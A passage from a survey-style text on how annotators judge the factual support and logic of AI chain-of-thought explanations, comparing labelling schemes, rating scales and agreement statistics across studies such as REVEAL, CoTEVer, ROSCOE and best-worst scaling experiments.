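Eleven of the fourteen models attached a genuine quote to more than 90% of their claims, but the quotes often didn't fully support those claims. Claude Opus 5 had a genuine quote for 98.0% of its claims, yet the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In one case, Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, and its quote covered the dose and the purpose but not the week.

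The missing evidence was usually close by. When Zhang and colleagues had a model look for better quotes in the sections Opus 5 had already read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. An annotator who saw only the original quotes would have marked down many of these claims because they were poorly quoted, so it is safer to show each quote with the text around it.

Relying on quotes from the model that wrote the explanation is also risky, because the model is choosing evidence for its own statements and is unlikely to quote a passage that contradicts them. In this study, quotes that contradicted the claim were very rare. A separate search might at least find the sentence about soy.

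Someone may later want to know what evidence a label was based on. In CoTEVer the annotator ticks the document used, but in a long document this doesn't identify the relevant sentence. REVEAL's annotators could paste the relevant words into their written justifications, which is more exact but only helps when they do it. The log in ragR stores the full text of every retrieved piece, with an identifier and the time. Storing the text matters most for the live web, where pages may change after the label is made.

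### Starting from the passage

*Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2024) starts with a passage and looks for the sentences that should cite it, whereas all these other designs start with a step and look for a passage. Models wrote fact-checking explanations for political claims and had to cite numbered evidence passages. The researchers picked one passage at random and removed the citations to it from the explanation. Annotators then read the passage and the whole explanation, and either marked every sentence that should cite the passage or answered that none should.

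The score compares the annotator's marks with the citations that the model had originally made. *Precision* is the share of marked sentences that had cited the passage, and *recall* is the share of citing sentences that the annotator marked. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the model cited the passage in one sentence, and the annotator marked that sentence and one other, the annotator's precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

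Five people annotated each of 100 claims. For GPT-4's explanations, the average F1 was 0.63 when people had chosen the evidence and 0.74 when GPT-4 had chosen it. LLaMA 2, a weaker model, scored 0.49 in both cases. The advantage of GPT-4's own choices may not be real, because the human annotators checked only one passage per claim. When GPT-4 was the annotator and checked every passage, its explanations scored higher with evidence chosen by people (0.67) than with evidence chosen by GPT-4 (0.60).

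The reversed design avoids unclear references because the annotator sees each sentence in context, so nobody has to rewrite "Brown" as "Jaylen Brown". But a low score is hard to interpret, since the model may have cited the wrong passage or the annotator may have missed the connection. Two passages may also support the same sentence when the model cited only one, and correctly marking the sentence for the other passage then lowers the precision score. A high score can also mislead, because if every other sentence still has its citation, the annotator can easily guess which one had its citation removed.

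For rating steps, the main advantage is that an annotator can read a passage once and use it to rate several steps. An annotator with the document on harbor seals could see that it bears on both GPT-3's first step about the Pacific and its conclusion about Washington. The drawback is that annotators can rate only the steps for which someone has already found a passage. Any step that no retrieved passage mentions, true or false, would go unmarked.

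## What annotators are asked about each step

Annotators need a specific question to answer about each step and its evidence. "Is this step good?" is too vague, because a step can be bad in several unrelated ways. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) illustrates this with a problem about concert tickets. Tickets cost $40 each. Mr. Doe buys ten, and Mr. Benson buys twelve and gets 5% off each ticket after the tenth. The question is how much Mr. Benson pays.

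The solution reaches the right answer, $476, but three of its six steps have faults. The first works out what Mr. Doe paid, which is correct but useless. The fourth gives the discount as $0.02 per ticket, although the third gave it as $2. The fifth subtracts two discounts of $2 from $480 and gets $478. An annotator who could give each step only one score might mark all three equally low, for different reasons. An evidence passage wouldn't help with any of them, because none is a false statement about the outside world.

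Most schemes ask annotators several narrow questions about each step. Does the step help to answer the original question? Does it state a fact, draw an inference, or both? Does the retrieved passage support it? Does it follow from the earlier steps? Does it add anything new?

### Labels for support

REVEAL's annotators answer the question about support with one of four labels. The table illustrates the labels with made-up steps that answer the question "Was there ever a sea in Hooke Crater?" The evidence for judging them is a passage that CoTEVer retrieved for its question about the Hooke Sea. According to the passage, Hooke Crater is on Mars, is 139 km across and is named after the physicist Robert Hooke.

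| Label | Meaning | Example of a step |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | Everything in the step is correct according to the passage | Hooke Crater is on Mars. |
| Partially supported | The passage backs all the important information, but not some lesser detail | Hooke Crater, which astronomers named in the 1970s, is on Mars. |
| Contradicted | The passage conflicts with something in the step | Hooke Crater is on the Moon. |
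| Unsupported | The passage fails to back something important, but doesn't conflict with the step | Water once filled Hooke Crater. |

If a step makes two important claims and the passage supports only one, the step should be labelled "unsupported" rather than "partially supported". The choice between these labels therefore depends on which claims are important to the question. If someone had asked when the crater got its name, the step in the second row would be unsupported.

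GPT-3's step was that the Hooke Sea is a sea in Antarctica, and Kim and colleagues use the crater passage to show this is wrong. Under REVEAL's definitions, the passage contradicts the step only if the annotator assumes the sea and the crater are the same place. The passage doesn't mention a sea, so a strict annotator would choose "unsupported".

Jacovi and colleagues modelled their labels on the Attributable to Identified Sources framework. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) as a common way to measure whether sources back what a model writes. They tested it on conversational answers, summaries and text generated from tables. The framework basically calls for a yes-or-no decision about whether a source fully backs a piece of text, as *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025)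 explains.

In the journal version, Rashkin et al. (2023) base the definition on a sentence's *explicature*, a linguistic term for the full statement the sentence makes once the reader has filled in what the context supplies. REVEAL's automatic rewriting of steps is meant to produce this kind of statement.

REVEAL keeps the strict definition of "yes" and divides "no" into three categories. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* also describes AttrScore, a 2023 method that makes a similar division with the labels attributable, extrapolatory, contradictory and non-attributable.

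In REVEAL, an explanation passes only if every factual step is fully supported, so the extra labels don't affect whether it passes. They are more useful for fixing the explanation, because a passage that contradicts a step often contains the correct information, whereas an unsupported step may need another search. Only about 6% of the step-passage pairs in REVEAL were contradictions.

### One task for logic and one for facts

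In REVEAL's first task, annotators assume that all stated facts are true and answer three questions about each step. Is it relevant? Does it add new information, make an inference, or do both? If it makes an inference, is the inference correct? The second task covers the support for factual steps.

In the explanation that wrongly made Texas bigger than California, the assumption means that only the step with the false number for Texas fails. The comparison and the final answer both count as correct inferences. If annotators judged facts and logic together, they might mark all three steps wrong, and one false number would count as three mistakes.

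In REVEAL, the correctness of a logical step is undefined only if an earlier step contains a logical error. The false number isn't a logical error, so the last two steps about Texas keep their labels.

When a step combines a fact with an inference, the annotator judging logic assumes the outside facts are right, and the annotator judging support assumes the inference is right. Only about 1% of REVEAL's steps do this, but such steps are common in CoTEVer's format, where the last answer often contains the whole argument.

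In GPT-3's last answer about the bitcoin, for example, an annotator judging support would find that the price was out of date. An annotator judging logic would accept the price but should still reject the inference, because a single price can't show whether a bitcoin could *ever* cover the cost of the car. An annotator who checked only the facts would miss this second mistake.

Jacovi and colleagues are concerned that judging support and judging logic interfere with each other because the two tasks are so different. To judge support, an annotator has to read a paragraph closely and compare it with one step, without any other context. To judge logic, the annotator has to think about the whole argument, including what might be missing, and draw on background knowledge. That knowledge can cause mistakes when judging support, because someone who already knows that a step is true may label it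 supported even though the paragraph doesn't back it.

This reasoning is plausible, but Jacovi and colleagues don't report a comparison with annotators who did both tasks at once. After feedback in the pilot rounds, they did assign some annotators to only one task, which at least suggests that some people were better at one than the other.

The separate labels show which kind of problem is more common, which a single score per explanation would have hidden. In the main part of REVEAL, 77.3% of explanations had at least one step that was not fully supported, while 18.5% had a logical error. Some of the unsupported steps were still true.

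The question about relevance was less useful, because annotators marked 98.6% of the steps relevant. In REVEAL, an irrelevant step also doesn't make an explanation fail. The question would probably be more useful for the long texts that reasoning models write, which contain many redundant passages.

### The harbor seals under both schemes

GPT-3's explanation about harbor seals is a good test of these questions because it is easy to misjudge where its error is. The next table applies REVEAL's scheme to the explanation, using the CoTEVer document that places harbor seals on the east and west coasts of the United States.

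| Step | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You can see harbor seals in the Pacific Ocean. | Factual | Fully supported |
| Washington D.C. is not in the Pacific Ocean. | Factual | True, but checking it requires a passage about Washington |
| Therefore you cannot see harbor seals in Washington D.C. | Logical | Incorrect inference |

The conclusion would follow only if harbor seals lived nowhere but the Pacific, and neither earlier step states this. The same argument would show that you cannot see cows in Washington, because you can see cows in France and Washington is not in France.

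In their introduction, Kim and colleagues write that the first step "missed the point" that the seals also live on the east coast. This criticism is fair, since that fact matters to the question, and it describes the problem better than their later statement that the document contradicts the step.

For the crustacean question, they similarly accept that GPT-3's statement about crabs living in the ocean may be correct in general, and classify the problem as insufficient knowledge. That description would also fit the seal explanation.

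CoTEVer's star ratings can't distinguish an incomplete step from a contradicted one. An annotator might give the first step two stars for leaving out the east coast, and the third step two stars for its bad inference. A later reader would have to work out what the annotator had objected to, with some clues from the ticked document and the corrected text.

The CoTEVer paper doesn't make clear what the stars measure. Its main text presents them as a judgement of correctness, but the caption of its overview diagram describes five stars as "most relevant". The step about the Pacific is true and relevant, so it could get five stars under either interpretation.

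This could cause errors in any data built from the ratings. Kim and colleagues suggest that a step with one star, paired with the ticked document, can serve as an example of a refuted claim. If an annotator agreed with them about the seals and gave the first step one star, a document that places harbor seals on the west coast would wrongly count as proof that they can't be seen in the Pacific.

REVEAL's scheme avoids this mistake, but it relies on both annotators reading the step the same way. Suppose the annotator judging logic takes the first step to mean that the seals live only in the Pacific, and so passes the conclusion because it follows. If the annotator judging support reads the first step literally, that step passes too, and nobody catches the error.

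The questionnaire's wording could also lead annotators to accept the error. Jacovi and colleagues define a logical step as correct if it can be inferred from the earlier steps, but their questionnaire asks whether the inference is "consistent with the previous steps". The conclusion about Washington is consistent with the earlier steps in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't contradict them, but it doesn't follow from them. The answer options do refer to a "correct inference", which suggests the stricter meaning, but it would be safer to ask, "If the earlier steps are true, does this step have to be true?"

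That question might be too strict for explanations that use probabilities or estimates. For these, an annotator could instead judge whether the earlier steps make the conclusion likely.

### Checklists of errors

Another approach is to give annotators a list of possible errors. In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) did this to test a set of automatic scores for explanations. Five expert annotators answered nine yes-or-no questions about the steps and gave each explanation overall ratings for quality and coherence. The explanations came from GPT-3 and other models of that time. The table adds up the results for all five question collections, which contain 965 explanations. An explanation with several kinds of error counts in several rows.

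| Type of error | What the annotator looks for | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | The explanation lacks information it needs | 396 |
| Factuality | The step conflicts with the text of the problem | 165 |
| Coherency and logic | The conclusion contradicts earlier steps or lacks enough backing | 159 |
| Redundancy | The information is right, but the answer doesn't need it | 86 |
| Commonsense | The step gets general knowledge wrong | 85 |
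| Grammar | The language is faulty or unnatural | 31 |
| Hallucination | The information is not in the problem, and is irrelevant or wrong | 27 |
| Repetition | An earlier step already contains the information | 10 |
| Arithmetic | The calculation is wrong | 10 |

Missing steps were by far the most common error, affecting 41% of the explanations. Checking each sentence against a passage wouldn't reliably find this error, because a missing step has no sentence to check. The paper lists the question about missing steps among those for individual steps, but the question's wording refers to the whole response.

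The table gives little information about how often models get outside facts wrong, because most of the problems came with a text that contained the necessary information, and "factuality" here means agreement with that text. Only the rows for commonsense and hallucination could include facts someone would need to look up. For open questions like the one about harbor seals, false facts would probably make up a larger share.

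The checklist works well on the seal explanation. The first step passes, but the third has a logical error because it lacks enough support, and the explanation is missing a step about where else the seals live. Annotators therefore answer "yes" twice for the same fault, so adding up the errors would make the explanation look worse than it is.

Some of the categories also overlap. GPT-3's statement that Soylent uses pea protein fits "hallucination" because it is outside information and false. An annotator who considers Soylent's ingredients general knowledge might mark "commonsense" as well, or instead. Without a retrieved document, the annotator might not notice the error.

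Answering this many questions takes time and skill. Golovneva and colleagues found that anonymous crowd workers struggled to label the explanations accurately, even when their pay averaged more than $30 an hour. The experts averaged 754 seconds per session of up to five explanations, or at least two and a half minutes per explanation.

### When the annotator cannot tell

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* describes a shorter list of questions. Eight annotators judged whether each step was relevant, had correct arithmetic, was logically consistent and was correct overall. For the last question, they could answer that they were unable to evaluate the step, because they lacked the expertise or for another reason, and they explained why in a note.

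REVEAL has no "cannot evaluate" option, and "unsupported" is not a good substitute because it describes the passage rather than the annotator's ability to judge it. Suppose a step states that clubs from Spain's La Liga have won a certain football competition more often than any other league's clubs, and the passage lists the winners. A football fan might see that the list supports the step, but someone who didn't know which clubs play in La Liga could only label the step unsupported. If that person could answer "cannot evaluate", the researchers would know to ask a different annotator instead of running another search. Annotators could also use the option to skip difficult steps, so it makes sense to require a reason.

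The instructions for logical consistency again combine two ideas. Consistency usually means that a step's conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can also mean that the step doesn't contradict earlier ones. The harbor seal conclusion would be consistent only in the second sense.

According to the paper, 98% of the errors that annotators marked were errors of relevance, arithmetic or consistency. This doesn't show that asking about those three is enough for factual explanations, because none of them directly covers a false statement about the world. Two of the three datasets, school mathematics and coin-flip puzzles, require few outside facts. The third, yes-or-no questions about common knowledge, does require them, so annotators may have put some false facts under one of the existing headings.

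### Restating the answer

A step can be true, relevant and fully supported without explaining anything. For example, one StrategyQA question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. An explanation that only states that he could doesn't tell the reader why, while one that says he is a person and people can ride horses at least gives a reason.

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) built an automatic score meant to give no credit for restating the answer. To check it, they had three annotators judge each of the explanations that four models wrote for 229 StrategyQA questions. The annotators first decided whether the explanation justified the given answer. If it did, they chose how much information it added beyond the question and answer: none, a little, some or enough. An explanation that didn't justify the answer scored −1, and the four levels of added information scored 0 to 3.

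The average score for how informative the explanations seemed was 2.69 for GPT-4, 2.32 for GPT-3.5, 1.16 for a small version of Llama 2 and 0.39 for Flan-T5. These scores don't measure whether the explanations were true. Annotators were instructed to ignore whether the answer was wrong, and Jiang and colleagues did not want them to judge facts from their own knowledge.

One of the paper's sample explanations shows how much this can leave out. The question is whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers, a baseball team in Los Angeles, to the White Sox in Chicago. The explanation puts the wall's length at 1,948 km, gives both teams' cities and answers yes. The two cities are about 2,800 km apart, so a wall of that length would be too short. The real wall is several times longer, which is why the answer is right. An annotator who didn't know the distance could easily conclude that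 the explanation justified the answer and added plenty of information. (The paper prints the same text for GPT-4 and Flan-T5, so it isn't clear which of them wrote it.)

Jiang and colleagues ask annotators about the explanation as a whole. Asking the same questions about each step would penalize some useful steps. For example, "People can ride horses" does little to justify the answer by itself, but it completes the argument when combined with the fact that Chuck Norris is a person. ROSCOE's question about repetition is better suited to individual steps, because annotators only have to compare the step with what came before it.

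### What a passage cannot settle

An evidence passage can help an annotator notice a gap in an explanation, but it isn't enough to judge whether the explanation is complete. The document about harbor seals mentions the east coast, so an annotator might wonder why GPT-3 left it out. Whether the omission matters depends on the question. If someone had asked whether harbor seals live anywhere in the Pacific, the first step would have been a complete answer.

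How informative a step is depends on how much it adds to the question and the earlier steps. A step that repeats the previous one adds nothing, even if a passage fully supports it.

An explanation can also be clear without being true. ROSCOE's coherence rating covers whether the explanation is easy to follow, even if it fails to address the problem. GPT-3's three sentences about the seals would rate well because they are short, plain and in a sensible order, but these qualities also make the bad inference easier to miss.

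Annotators can judge all of these qualities from the question and the whole explanation, without retrieved documents. In REVEAL's scheme, questions about them would fit best in the first task, because an annotator who sees only one step and one passage can't tell whether something is missing from the rest of the explanation.

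## Choosing a rating scale

Researchers also have to decide which answers to offer annotators, such as CoTEVer's stars or REVEAL's named labels. This decision affects how much annotators appear to agree and how researchers can later use the answers.

### What a score from 1 to 5 records

Likert ratings are named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who in 1932 published a method for measuring attitudes by asking people how much they agree with a statement.

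If an annotator gives one step four stars and another three, the scores record that the annotator thinks the first is better, but not by how much. A step might lose its fifth star over a missing date, while the difference between two stars and one might be the difference between a half-truth and a falsehood.

Unequal gaps between levels make it harder to combine several people's scores. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, discuss this problem for a six-level truthfulness scale running from "pants-on-fire" to "true". Suppose four people rate a statement "pants-on-fire" and six rate it "false", the next level up. For another statement, six choose "false" and four choose "true". The most common answer and the median are "false" for both statements. If the levels are numbered 0 to 5, the averages are 0.6 and 2.6. Averaging preserves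 the difference, but it assumes that the levels are equally spaced, which, strictly, nothing justifies. Even so, the average matched expert verdicts better than the median did in their data.

The middle of the scale is ambiguous too. An annotator might give three stars because half of the step is right, or because the passage is confusing and three seems safe. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, allowed fractional scores "to express uncertainty or fine-grained distinctions", so a 3.5 in their data could mean either. Asking about confidence in a separate question would avoid this ambiguity.

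People also differ in how severe they are. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, separate severity from quality with a Rasch model, a statistical model from educational and psychological testing:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that an annotator chooses point *k* on the scale. For a step, θ would be its underlying quality, δ the difficulty of scoring well on this question, α the annotator's severity and τₖ the threshold for point *k*. Suppose a typical annotator is equally likely to give a step a 3 or a 4. If another annotator's severity is one unit higher, the odds of a 4 against a 3 fall from 1 to about 0.37, so that person would choose the 4 over the 3 only 27% of the time. Researchers can estimate severity only if annotators rate some of the same steps, because otherwise low scores might just mean that someone received worse steps.

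The model can also be used to find points on the scale that don't work. An annotator is more likely to choose 3 than 2 when quality is above the threshold for 3, and more likely to choose 4 than 3 when it is above the threshold for 4. If the threshold for 4 is the lower of the two, 3 is never the most likely answer.

Close agreement between raters doesn't show that every point on a scale is useful. Sachdeva and Boudol studied ratings of hateful comments, and their human data had nine five-point questions. After points were merged to improve the scale, only two questions kept all five points and four had just two. When nine language models answered the original questions, the thresholds for the question about violence were out of order. Yet on that question the models' Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.758, where 1 is perfect.

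### Writing down what the points mean

An *anchor* is a short description of what a point on the scale means. Annotators need anchors so that they rate the same thing. CoTEVer's stars, for example, could stand for either correctness or relevance. GPT-3's step "The Hooke Sea is a sea in Antarctica" is false, but the whole answer depends on it. One annotator could reasonably give it one star for correctness, and another could give it five for relevance. The average of three stars would be wrong as a rating of either correctness or relevance.

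Anchors work best when they all describe the same quality. In *TADDLE*, Duan and Li (2026) had experts score machine-written reviews of scientific papers from 1 to 5, using a written description of each score that covered several qualities, including factual errors, helpfulness and bias. A review scores 2 if it has multiple factual errors and almost no constructive advice, but one with multiple factual errors and excellent advice doesn't fit any of the five descriptions.

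The draft scale below covers only support. In the examples, the question is whether harbor seals live and breed off New York, and the passage states only that their Atlantic range runs from the Canadian Arctic to New York and occasionally the Carolinas.

| Score | Anchor | Example of a step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The passage backs everything in the step | Harbor seals live off New York. |
| 4 | The passage backs everything important, but not a lesser detail | Harbor seals, which eat fish, live off New York. |
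| 3 | The passage backs one important claim, but not another | Harbor seals live and breed off New York. |
| 2 | The passage backs nothing important, but doesn't conflict with the step | Harbor seals breed off New York. |
| 1 | The passage conflicts with something in the step | Harbor seals live only in the Pacific. |

REVEAL would label the steps scoring 2 and 3 both "unsupported", so the draft scale makes one distinction that REVEAL doesn't. A separate "cannot evaluate" option would keep annotators from using 3 to mean "unsure".

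Some cases remain unclear. If a step gives the width of Hooke Crater as 140 km and the passage gives 139 km, the two conflict. An annotator who read the anchors literally would give this rounded figure the same score as a claim that the crater is on the Moon. The scores, like REVEAL's labels, also depend on how much background knowledge the annotator has.

The order of the bottom two points is also debatable. A step that scores 2 may still be true, so moving such steps to the middle would make sense on a scale from false to true. But then 3 would cover both half-supported steps and steps without any relevant evidence. Averages would be misleading on either scale. If one annotator gives a step a 5 and another gives it a 1, the average is 3, which stands for "backs one important claim, but not another", even though neither annotator meant that.

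### Alternatives to a numbered scale

The simplest alternative is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the passage supports everything in the step. This avoids unequal gaps between ratings and an ambiguous middle rating, but strict and lenient annotators may still set different thresholds for a yes. A step with one unsupported detail also gets the same answer as a completely fabricated one.

Named categories, such as REVEAL's labels, distinguish those cases without ranking them, so researchers don't have to decide whether "unsupported" is better than "contradicted". They can count the labels, but averaging them would make little sense.

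A continuous scale, such as a slider from 0 to 100, lets annotators make finer distinctions. In *magnitude estimation*, annotators score each item relative to a reference, giving 200, for example, to an item twice as good as a reference scored 100. Annotators don't always use the extra precision. On the 0-to-100 scale that Roitero and colleagues tested, 35% of scores were multiples of 10, although these make up 11% of the available values.

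In pairwise choice, annotators decide which of two items is better, so they don't need to agree on what four stars means. The drawback is that comparing every pair among *n* items takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 choices, or 4,950 for 100 steps.

*Best-worst scaling* reduces this work. Annotators see a small set of items, usually four, and choose the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. Two choices have settled five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. Each item appears in several sets, and its score is

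(times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

An item that appears in eight sets and is best in five and worst in one scores (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5.

Both comparative methods give only relative results. Someone who compares four false steps still has to choose a best one, and its high score wouldn't mean that it was true. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, suggest combining comparisons with ratings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings using both 1-to-5 ratings and pairwise choices. The experts' rankings agreed with one another more closely when they came from pairwise choices (Kendall's *W* of 0.795) than from ratings (0.697), where 1 means identical rankings. Zhao and colleagues then used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to place the rankings on the 1-to-5 scale. Factual steps would similarly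 need ratings against the evidence to establish where in the ranking "supported" begins.

### Experiments that compare scales

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) compared 1-to-5 ratings with best-worst scaling in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. Four models summarized each of 100 news articles from CNN/DM and 100 from XSum. Three crowd workers judged how consistent each summary was with its article. For best-worst scaling, they chose the most and least consistent of the four summaries of each article.

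The researchers also tried two variants of their own. One extended the ratings to 10 points. In the other, called value learning, workers chose the best and worst summaries, then rated the difference between them on a three-point scale. The table shows alpha for individual summaries, along with split-half reliability, the correlation between the models' scores from two separate halves of the annotations.

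| Method | Alpha, CNN/DM | Alpha, XSum | Split-half, CNN/DM | Split-half, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.044 | 0.220 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 0.129 | 0.295 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.158 | 0.248 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Value learning | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Best-worst scaling did much better than five-point ratings on CNN/DM, but had little advantage on XSum. Tang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Most CNN/DM summaries were good, and the four models' average ratings ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02. Workers could rate all four summaries 4 or 5, but best-worst scaling forced them to look for differences. On XSum, the averages ranged from 2.79 to 3.43, so ratings could separate the models too.

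Value learning had the highest alpha on both collections, although its lead over 10-point ratings on XSum was tiny. Its alpha was still only about 0.3, so workers disagreed a lot about individual summaries. The split-half figures are higher because they are based on each model's average, but each correlation uses only four models.

The case for best-worst scaling looks stronger in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017). Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. The researchers collected about 64,000 answers with each method, split each method's answers in half and compared the two halves' rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings from −4 to 4. When the same worker rated a term twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

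However, this comparison counts a choice among four terms as one answer, the same as a rating of one term. Workers therefore considered each term 80 times with best-worst scaling and only 20 times with ratings. Under the standard formula for the effect of adding ratings, quadrupling their number would raise the correlation from 0.95 to about 0.99. The overall advantage may come from getting more comparisons out of each answer, which is still useful if choosing among four terms takes little longer than rating one. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not compare how much effort the two methods take.

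Best-worst scaling had a larger advantage on difficult phrases. For 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with the rating scale. Four times as many ratings would raise the 0.17 only to about 0.45. But four short phrases are much easier to compare than four factual steps with their evidence.

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, reached a different conclusion. They had workers judge three chatbots' replies in 50 conversations, with 40 workers for each method. In two of the methods, workers scored each reply relative to a human-written reply, whose value was fixed at 100 in one method and calculated by a program in the other. The table shows agreement as an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect.

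| Method | Readability | Coherence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 6 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 33 minutes |
| Numbers relative to 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 42.8 minutes |
| Numbers relative to a calculated value | 0.83 | 0.81 | 43 minutes |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.75 | 0.80 | 32.5 minutes |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales are more consistent than either alternative. But every continuous scale in the study came with a numerical reference, so the study can't separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the reference. When workers used the fixed reference of 100, their scores for readability and coherence had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.10 for the six-point ratings. These workers may have been making one overall judgement relative to the reference, as Santhanam and Shaikh suspect.

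The experiment by Roitero and colleagues is closer to rating steps against evidence, because workers searched the web for evidence and had to cite a page. Ten workers judged each of 180 political statements on each of three scales, with 3, 6 and 101 levels, giving 5,400 judgements. Alpha was between 0.066 and 0.131 on all three scales, and agreement with expert verdicts was similar across them. The 101-level scale was harder to use, and 25% of the workers who started with it completed the task, compared with 35% for three levels and 33% for six. Workers found their own evidence, so some disagreements may have come from reading different pages.

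More recently, Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. On the 25 items about whether an answer was truthful, the reliability of the group's scores was 0.881 for 0 to 5, 0.834 for 0 to 10 and 0.826 for 0 to 100. On summaries, the 0-to-100 scale did best, with 0.963 against 0.930 for 0 to 5. With only 25 items of each kind, these small differences are weak evidence for any one scale.

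None of these experiments involved rating the steps of an explanation against retrieved passages. Together, they suggest that best-worst scaling helps when items are similar in quality and easy to compare. They give little reason to expect that adding points to a scale will make people much better at judging facts.

### Merging points

Researchers sometimes collect five-point scores and then merge them into two groups, such as pass and fail. Merging can't reduce *raw agreement*, the share of items on which two people give the same answer, and usually raises it. But chance agreement rises too, because two people who guess are more likely to match when there are fewer options.

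Duan and Li's study of machine-written reviews shows the effect. Two annotators gave the same score to 52 of 90 reviews, or 57.8%. After merging scores of 1 to 3 into "low" and 4 to 5 into "high", they agreed on 76 reviews, or 84.4%. One annotator had put 63 reviews in the high group and the other 61, so they would have agreed on about 57.1% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

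(0.844 − 0.571) / (1 − 0.571) = 0.64

On the original five-point scale, a weighted version of kappa was 0.73. It penalizes disagreements by the square of their size, so a one-point difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point difference. This suited the data well because no two scores were more than two points apart. After merging, 14 disagreements remained, at least 11 of them between a 3 and a 4. These were minor on the five-point scale but counted as full disagreements on the two-point scale.

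With a penalty proportional to the size of the disagreement, kappa rose from 0.56 on five points to 0.64 on two. Whether merging seems to raise or lower agreement depends on how much a one-point difference matters to the researcher, so these results don't show that merging made the annotators less reliable.

Merging levels raised kappa in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), where two people labelled a model's answers on a five-level scale of how far it had corrected itself. Kappa was 0.68 after the levels were merged into two, while the paper gives the five-level value as 0.54 in one place and 0.45 in another. Warrens (2010) provides a general result, stated in the paper's title, *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*. A researcher could therefore get a better figure just by choosing which levels to merge, so it is important to fix the grouping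 before looking at the scores.

Raw agreement can also mislead when researchers compare different criteria. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), the people grading students' answers agreed unanimously on 46.8% of answers for a yes-or-no criterion about argumentation, but on only 16.5% for a 0-to-3 criterion about coherence. Yet alpha was lower for the argumentation criterion (0.173) than for the coherence criterion (0.302).

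### Which scale to use

Named labels are the best default for checking factual steps against evidence. They make clear what is wrong with a step, while a score of 2 does so only if everyone remembers what the number means. If the only goal is to decide whether an explanation passes, a yes-or-no question about full support is enough and is easier to explain.

Best-worst scaling or pairwise choice makes more sense for ranking several explanations of the same question, especially when all of them are fairly good. Annotators can then read one set of evidence and compare the explanations against it. Both methods are poor ways to judge separate steps that each have their own evidence. With three passages of about 100 words per step, as in REVEAL, an annotator would have to read about 1,200 words before choosing the best and worst of four steps.

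A five-point scale with anchors suits qualities that come in degrees, such as how clear or informative an explanation is. Researchers should use several annotators and report the spread of their scores as well as the average. A continuous scale is a natural choice for recording an annotator's confidence as a probability that the label is right.

When researchers don't yet know how they will use the data, they should collect the more detailed labels. They can later merge "unsupported" and "contradicted" into "not supported", but splitting "not supported" into those two labels would require someone to reread the evidence.

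## Whether evidence makes judgements more accurate or quicker

CoTEVer doesn't test its claim that documents make a step easy to check, but several later experiments come close to doing so. Their results depend heavily on whether the evidence was compared with no help, a search engine, or the same text without highlighting.

### Passages compared with nothing

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. Other workers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, trying to make them as deceptive as possible. Half of the claims were true, including one that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Checking any of the claims took at least two sentences from Wikipedia, and the instructions discouraged those judging the claims from looking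 them up online.

The experiment had five groups of 16 people. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim, found by a search model and averaging 188 words each. Instead of the paragraphs, a third group saw a short explanation of whether the claim was true and why, which ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of 2023) generated from the same ten paragraphs. The fourth group saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The last saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. People in this experiment used the AI's explanation to help them check a claim, whereas in CoTEVer they check the explanation itself.

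ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right, overall and split by whether that verdict was right.

| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |
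| Two opposed explanations | about 69% | 73% | 56% |

The paper gives only the split results for the last two groups, so their overall figures are estimates from the other two columns and could be off by a point or two.

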